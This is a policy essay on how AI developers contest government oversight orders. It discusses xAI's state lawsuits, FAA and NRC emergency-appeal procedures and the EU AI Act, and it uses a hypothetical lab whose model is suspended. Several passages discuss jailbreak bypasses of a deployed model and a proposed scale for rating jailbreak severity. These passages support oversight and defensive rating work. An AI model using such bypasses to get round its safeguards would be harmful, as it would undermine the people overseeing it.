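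xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out its three arguments. It says the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that publishing trade secrets destroys its property, and that the law is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on. He criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported, but a company needs more than a possibility to get an injunction.

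On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to reverse that decision. The court had not ruled by November 28.

The free-speech argument matters most for its effect on other laws. Judges can review a disclosure law under three main standards. California wants rational basis review, which requires only that the state have a reasonable purpose. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a stronger connection between the law and an important interest. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with xAI, the transparency rules in California's SB 53 would be in danger, and courts elsewhere might follow it when considering New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Those laws deal with catastrophic risk, not copyright. Lawfare also warns that free-speech law is becoming less predictable, so legislators need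 to draft such rules more carefully.

A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". The trade-secret argument deserves some sympathy, because a competitor might learn something useful from a list of datasets. But xAI could have objected to disclosing particular details without challenging the state's general power to require disclosure. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply with it.

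A 2024 Colorado law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring. On April 9, 2026, before the law took effect, xAI sued on six constitutional grounds. xAI argued that the law made developers promote the state's views on controversial subjects such as racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Two weeks later, the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

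Colorado repealed the law on May 14 and replaced it with a narrower one about transparency and consumers' rights. xAI's lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but they were already working toward a replacement. The governor's working group had published its proposal on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, as National Law Review reported, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traces the new law to several years of negotiation.

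The suit's one clear effect has been to delay enforcement, and xAI has not had to persuade a judge of its arguments to get that delay. In April Colorado agreed not to enforce the old law or any replacement passed that session until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and the court made this an order. The pause also covers violations that happen in the meantime. xAI doesn't have to file its request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the detailed rules, and the court's docket showed no such request in mid-November. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless the case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The magistrate judge thought the pause would not harm people outside the case. That was reasonable in April, when no law was yet in force, but it will be less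 so if the new law takes effect and someone loses a job because of a faulty system while the pause is still in place.

A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026 bans AI tools for creating fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI says the law is so broad that it also restricts lawful speech. The company sued on July 27, nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and asked for an emergency order two days later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge denied the request because the delay suggested the harm wasn't immediate.

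On September 4 the judge also denied a longer injunction, mainly for the same reason, and found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" in the state's favor. The judge didn't discuss in the opinion whether xAI is likely to win the case. xAI appealed that day, and the state can impose fines while the case proceeds, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

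It is too early to say what these cases will do to state regulators, beyond taking up some of their lawyers' time.

### Narrow and broad grounds

A company can challenge the facts behind one order, the procedure that produced it, the agency's legal power to issue it, or the agency's right to exist in its present form. Disputing the facts would presumably do the least lasting damage to the agency, and challenging its right to exist would do the most.

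| Dispute | Main ground | The regulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Legal power | Same limit restored after seven years; better analysis, but slow rules |
| Asbestos | Facts and procedure, with a strict reading of the law | No new bans for 25 years, then a stronger statute |
| MetLife | Facts and procedure | Power intact but unused |
| GE Capital | None | Power intact; the company became less risky |
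| 23andMe | None | New review method and more expertise |
| SpaceX | The agency's structure | Some cases blocked; less independence, mostly for other reasons |
| xAI | Constitutional limits on the states | Colorado's law on hold; the other two in force |

The cases fit that expectation poorly. The asbestos companies and MetLife each mostly challenged a single decision, and regulators then stopped using the powers behind those decisions. The benzene case changed what OSHA had to prove for every chemical, yet OSHA later restored its benzene limit.

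The work an agency must do before it can try again seems to matter more. Suppose an AI agency has 30 analysts and a decision to suspend a model takes 3 analyst-years, so it can make ten such decisions a year. Larkfield then wins its case because the agency didn't estimate the costs and benefits of every milder restriction on Heron. If that ruling raises the work to 15 analyst-years per decision, the agency can make only two a year, and the other eight may have concerned models far more dangerous than Heron. A ruling that the agency had confused Heron's transcripts with another company's would add almost no work, because the agency would only need to label its files properly.

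So a lab should consider the rule it is asking the judge to adopt, as well as how modest its complaint sounds. Larkfield could argue that the agency ignored evidence it had, without also arguing that the law requires a full cost-benefit study. It could ask the judge to send the decision back for correction and leave the suspension in force meanwhile, which American courts sometimes do when an agency can probably fix its mistake. Larkfield's lawyers may object that dropping a good argument serves their client poorly. They have a point if the company could go bankrupt, but a lab that says it wants oversight has told the public that it has goals besides winning.

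Sometimes a company has to make a broader argument to be honest. Better evidence wouldn't justify the order to stop training, because the law covers only public release. Larkfield should say so, since other companies may receive the same order. It can still ask the court to rule only on what the statute covers. Congress can amend a statute with an ordinary bill, but that wouldn't undo a ruling that the Constitution forbids such orders. For this reason, the free-speech argument in California could do more damage than the trade-secrets argument, even though both attack the same modest law.

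A company that disputes an agency's facts usually has to wait for the agency's final decision before it can go to court. In 2023, in *Axon Enterprise v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Supreme Court let companies go straight to a trial court if they claim that the agency's structure is unconstitutional. This gives a lab with an ordinary complaint about mislabeled transcripts a reason to challenge the agency's structure, since it may get before a judge sooner that way.

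## Appeal procedures that let a company obey and object

A lab with an ordinary complaint about mislabeled transcripts shouldn't have to challenge its regulator's structure to get a quick hearing. If it can obey an order tonight and show its evidence to a neutral judge next week, it has little reason to stall or defy the order. Stalling and defiance become more attractive when its only options are a year-long lawsuit or an appeal to the officials who issued the order. How a lab should respond therefore depends partly on the appeal procedure legislators have given it.

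American aviation and nuclear regulators have long been able to issue orders that take effect at once. The recipient has to obey first but can object almost immediately.

### Emergency orders in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, airlines and aircraft makers need to operate. Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), the FAA must first tell the holder its reasons and must normally hear the holder's answer. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency. An appeal ordinarily puts the order on hold until the board decides.

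In an emergency, the FAA can skip the hearing and make its order effective immediately, though it still has to give reasons. The holder must surrender the certificate, as the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* explains. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* then sets a tight schedule:

1. The holder has 2 days to ask the NTSB to review whether there is really an emergency. A letter is enough, with a copy of the order attached.
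2. The FAA has 2 days to reply.
3. One of the board's judges rules within 5 days of the request, without a hearing. If the holder wins, the order is on hold until the appeal ends.
4. A judge hears the appeal itself within 30 days and announces a decision at the end of the hearing.
5. Either side can appeal to the full board, which must finish within 60 days of the original appeal.

In the third step, the judge asks whether putting the order on hold would probably compromise aviation safety. The judge starts by assuming that the FAA's allegations are true, but can also consider evidence from both sides about whether the emergency is real. That assumption doesn't apply at the later hearing, where the board can reject the FAA's findings of fact.

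Weekends and holidays don't count toward the limits in the first three steps. If the same rules had applied to the order Anthropic received on Friday, June 12, a judge outside the Commerce Department would have ruled on its urgency by June 24, two days before the government let the first users back onto Mythos 5. The full hearing could have been as late as mid-July, after the dispute actually ended.

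A fast review can still be worthless. In 2000, Congress added the five-day ruling on whether to stay an FAA emergency order, after the agency had grounded Bob Hoover, a famous airshow pilot whom several doctors had found fit to fly. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* found that the first 24 people to ask for such a ruling all lost. At the time, judges had to accept everything the FAA alleged. One of the 24 was an airline dispatcher named Baird, whose training records the FAA had questioned. She sent the agency further proof in March 2000, heard nothing for about five months, and then received an emergency order. The judge called the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order. When AVweb asked the chief judge what circumstances could justify a stay, he replied that it "would be hard to think of any".

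Congress and the board have since improved the procedure. Judges may now consider evidence about the emergency, and the board no longer has to defer to the FAA's interpretation of its own rules. A holder who goes to federal district court is also entitled to "substantive independent and expedited review" of the decision to make an order immediate, according to the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*.

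But the starting assumption would still work poorly for AI, because a judge who began by assuming that the nerve-agent transcripts came from Heron would reject Larkfield's whole case from the start.

### Immediate orders in nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) procedure is slower but tests the evidence sooner. *Orders*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an NRC order to describe the violations or hazards behind it. The NRC can make the order effective immediately, "for stated reasons", if public health, safety or interest requires it or if the violation was willful. The recipient normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and can demand a hearing.

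The recipient can also ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) administrative judges to lift the order's immediate effect, but it must offer evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff then have five days to respond and must persuade the judges that adequate evidence supports both the order and its urgency. The judges should generally rule within 15 days, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

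Adequate evidence is a low standard, which the Commission compares to the probable cause police need for an arrest. The judges can't suspend the order while they consider the request. Even if they rule against the order, it stays in force until the Commission decides otherwise.

A dispute over a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, shows how this can go wrong. On August 24, 2020, the NRC's staff banned Joseph Shea from nuclear work for five years, accusing him of deliberately firing an employee, Beth Wetzel, for raising concerns about the workplace. Shea had consulted TVA's lawyers and a review board before he fired her. On September 22, he asked the judges to suspend the ban while he contested it.

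The judges granted Shea's motion on November 3, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order (Granting Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness)* (2020). They held that the staff had to provide adequate evidence that Shea knew he was acting wrongly, and that it had not done so. The ruling took 42 days instead of 15. Nuclear Employer Alert's *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness* explains that the decision was split and had no immediate effect because the case went on to the Commission.

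Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff withdrew their findings of deliberate misconduct after a Commission decision, according to the agency's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*. In November 2021 they also withdrew the related case against TVA, including a $606,942 penalty. The NRC eventually corrected itself, but Shea had remained banned even after two of the three judges found the evidence against him inadequate.

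| | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give reasons | The FAA | The NRC, which must also justify the urgency |
| Time to challenge the urgency | 2 days | Normally 20 days |
| First ruling | Within 5 days | Generally within 15 days, but 42 in Shea's case |
| Who rules | A judge at a separate agency | Judges within the NRC |
| The test | Would a stay probably compromise safety, if the allegations are true? | Does adequate evidence support the order and its urgency? |
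| Does the order bind meanwhile? | Yes | Yes |
| If the recipient wins | The order is on hold until the appeal ends | The order stays in force until the Commission decides |

An AI agency would do best to combine the nuclear test with the aviation deadlines and an outside judge. The agency could still take Heron offline within the hour, but it would soon have to show the transcripts to someone outside the agency. If some of the evidence were secret, Larkfield would need lawyers cleared to see it. Yahoo's lawyers had less access in 2008.

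Anthropic might well have lost under this test in June, because Amazon's report was more than suspicion. But officials gave at least three different reasons for that order, and the test would have required them to choose one, write it down and produce evidence for it. Anthropic could then have answered that reason. Research on process control suggests that the chance to respond matters to firms even when they lose.

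### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union gives companies more protection before an order than after it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and "request" that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Such a request is in effect an oversight order, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

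Article 94 of the act gives these companies the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how and when the decision can be challenged. It must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard before the authority acts. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

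The AI Office can also start a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting any measure. If the developer of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. Anthropic's promises in June served a similar purpose, but no legal procedure defined what would be enough.

A company that still objects can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. As in the United States, suing doesn't suspend the decision, so the company has to ask for interim relief and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they review only whether a withdrawal was lawful, and they usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions.

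The procedure is weakest in urgent cases, because "promptly" isn't a deadline and the authority that made the decision also conducts the review. If the Commission ordered Heron off the market, Larkfield would know the exact grounds but have no guaranteed date for a ruling by anyone else. A five-day limit like the one in aviation would fix this without delaying the original order.

### The June 2 executive order and the bills in Congress

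The American executive order of June 2, 2026 creates no appeal procedure for companies because officially there is nothing to appeal. The order is a weaker version of a draft that President Trump rejected on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency until August 1 to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) adds that these agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

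A company that wants to object may find a voluntary review more burdensome than a rule, although Trump presents the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as a refusal to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". A judge usually can't review an official's request to delay Heron, and because the test is classified, Larkfield may be unable to tell whether the government scored Heron correctly.

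Cooperating doesn't guarantee much either. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the order has no safe harbor process to protect a company that has gone through the review from later action. People close to Anthropic said the government had approved Fable 5's release, but the June order followed three days later.

The three main bills in Congress would let the government block models. If a statute creates such a power without its own appeal procedure, companies generally have to rely on ordinary judicial review. They might not get a hearing before an order takes effect, because, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes, the Administrative Procedure Act expressly authorizes immediately effective orders. Each bill would therefore benefit from its own rules on notice, reasons and appeal, though the most important rule differs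 from bill to bill.

A stay would be little use to a company waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act, because suspending a refusal doesn't produce an approval. The company could also wait months without a decision to challenge. It needs a deadline for the regulator's decision, written reasons for any refusal, and a chance to dispute the testers' report before the regulator relies on it.

The main concern with the SAFE AI Act is that its emergency halting orders would start long before most of its other measures. If the appeal procedure started with those later measures, the government could issue the bill's most drastic orders for a year and a half with only the ordinary courts to check them. The appeal procedure should therefore start on the same day as the power to issue halting orders.

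The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a judge reviewing an order under it would have to decide whether the agency's idea of danger was reasonable. Written reasons matter most here because they would be the closest thing to a standard for the next company to consult.

### Clearer standards before the dispute

Many disputes would be easier to settle, or wouldn't arise, if companies knew what could get a model blocked. Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser who called the June order cartoonish, centers his essay "What Should Be Done" on this point, as summarized in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. Ball thinks the executive order created "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime", and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to pass. He warned that this would break the AI industry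 within three to six months. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic at the end of June, so his prediction was never properly tested.

Ball would regulate the companies instead of their individual models, because models change too quickly for rules to keep up. Each lab would publish a safety framework. Private auditors would check whether the lab followed its framework and how it controlled the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had published a similar proposal for regulating large AI developers as entities.

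This would make many disputes more manageable, because a lab can hardly complain that it didn't know a standard it wrote itself. But the lab could write an easy standard. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and although he said the views were his own, the proposal gives labs considerable control over the rules. The proposal also doesn't deal with a serious flaw that somebody finds soon after a release, when the government would still need a way to stop the model immediately and the company a way to object.

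Finding people to judge these disputes could also be hard. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, estimates that the United States has perhaps 500 top AI researchers and doubts that any would leave a lab to become an auditor. An appeal board would need far fewer people than a system of auditors, and it could borrow some from universities for a few days at a time.

The scale that Anthropic proposed in June for rating bypasses, or jailbreaks, is a narrower standard. Its four scores work as follows:

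| Measure | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It could significantly speed up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

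Amazon's bypass would probably score low on capability gain, but its discoverability is more debatable. Finding it took expert researchers, yet Amazon's chief executive described it to the Treasury Secretary two days after Fable 5's release.

Even an agreed scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, because it rates one jailbreak at a time and somebody might still have found a better one. The proposal is also about how developers should respond. Anthropic says it will start deploying defenses immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, but the scale doesn't yet set a score at which a government may order a model offline. Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

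A regulator could base its response on how severe a jailbreak is. For example, it might let a company keep the model online while fixing a jailbreak that scores low on capability gain, and order an immediate suspension if capability gain and breadth are both high. Someone other than the developer should do the scoring, since Larkfield would otherwise be rating the flaws in its own product.

### Would appeals slow down urgent action?

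A regulator might reasonably worry that appeal rights would keep it from acting quickly. If an agency has to win a hearing before it can take a dangerous model offline, attackers can use the model in the meantime. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which required a court order first, has this problem. The aviation and nuclear procedures avoid it by letting the order take effect before the hearing.

A quick review can still do harm if the judge wrongly lets a dangerous model back online. Suppose an agency issues 100 orders to suspend models, 20 of them wrong, and each order lasts ten weeks if nobody reviews it. Each wrong order does 1 unit of harm a week, mostly to customers, so without review the wrong orders do 200 units of harm.

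A review after one week that lifts 14 of the 20 wrong orders reduces the total harm from wrong orders to 74 units. But suppose the judges also lift some of the right orders by mistake, and each mistake does 20 units of harm.

| Right orders lifted by mistake | Harm from wrong orders | Harm from mistaken lifting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 4 of 80 | 74 | 80 | 154 |
| 8 of 80 | 74 | 160 | 234 |

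The review is worthwhile if judges lift 5% of correct orders, but not if they lift 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they support holding the agency to a low standard at the first ruling, such as adequate evidence. The judge should quickly lift an order if the agency has little evidence for it, and leave close cases for the full hearing.

Appeals may also favor rich companies. A frontier lab can have a team of lawyers and engineers ready the same day, while a startup may not have a lawyer at all. The short deadlines help a little, because a company can spend only so much on lawyers in five days, and a typical NTSB hearing lasts only a day or two. But short deadlines can also lead companies without good advice to make mistakes. Of the first 24 requests in aviation, six failed on procedure: one was late, two didn't include the order, and three didn't give specific grounds. An AI agency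 could send a one-page appeal form with every order and pay for an adviser to help small companies fill it in.

The opposite danger is that an agency will treat too many cases as emergencies. In 2000 the FAA used an emergency order to revoke the certificate of a pilot named Esser over alleged violations about a year and a half old. The judge upheld it, reasoning that a situation can be an emergency because it is serious, even if it isn't urgent. Under that definition, an agency could avoid a prior hearing in almost any important case. An AI statute should require the agency to explain why it can't wait ten days, and should make an emergency order expire unless the agency renews it with fresh reasons.

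### What a lab can prepare in advance

A lab can improve its own side of the procedure without waiting for Congress. It needs someone whom officials can reach at any hour and who has the authority to switch a model off, even when the chief executive is away. Larkfield could give the agency the names of two people, at least one of whom is always on duty, and have the agency call them unannounced every few months.

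A tested shutdown plan is just as useful, since officials may allow only 90 minutes, as they first did in June. Larkfield should find out how long a shutdown would take, including for any copies of Heron that customers use through other companies' cloud services. It should also check that its engineers can shut Heron down without using Heron.

The plan should include partial shutdowns, which Anthropic had no way to carry out in June. If Larkfield has already verified which customers are hospitals, it can offer the agency a narrower measure and, if the agency agrees, keep defending the hospitals. It can also arrange to send everyone else's requests to an older, safer model. Anthropic already reroutes individual requests this way when Fable 5's safeguards block them.

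The lab also needs to prepare its evidence in advance, because two days is not enough time to start testing a model. Before each release, Larkfield could assemble a file of its test results, the weaknesses it knows about, and a comparison with other public models. It could leave a copy with an outside tester, so that nobody could accuse it of changing the results after the order arrived. The file should include unfavorable results, because a judge is more likely to believe Larkfield's account of the transcripts if Larkfield has already told the agency about Heron's other failures.

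Finally, the lab should publish a rule for when it will contest an order, while it doesn't yet know which order it will want to contest. Larkfield's rule might read as follows:

1. Larkfield will obey a binding order to stop at once, even if it thinks the order is wrong.
2. It will ask for written reasons the same day, and publish the order and its reply unless the law forbids it.
3. It will dispute the facts only after someone with no stake in the company has checked its evidence.
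4. While it contests an order to stop, it will seek exemptions only for people whom the order puts in danger.
5. If an order to act could do irreversible harm, it will ask for a stay before the deadline.
6. It will publish the outcome of every challenge, including those in which it turns out to have been wrong.

The third commitment could delay Larkfield's filing by a day or two, when it has only two days to file. Larkfield should therefore choose the outside checker in advance, and file a provisional objection if the check isn't finished in time.

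A company can rewrite its own rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. Larkfield could make that harder by requiring the approval of a director who owns no shares, and by promising to tell the agency about any exception before using it. Officials would also know from the rule that Larkfield won't defy an order to stop, and a badly behaved official might exploit that. This is a real drawback, but Larkfield would be giving up a threat it should almost never carry out.
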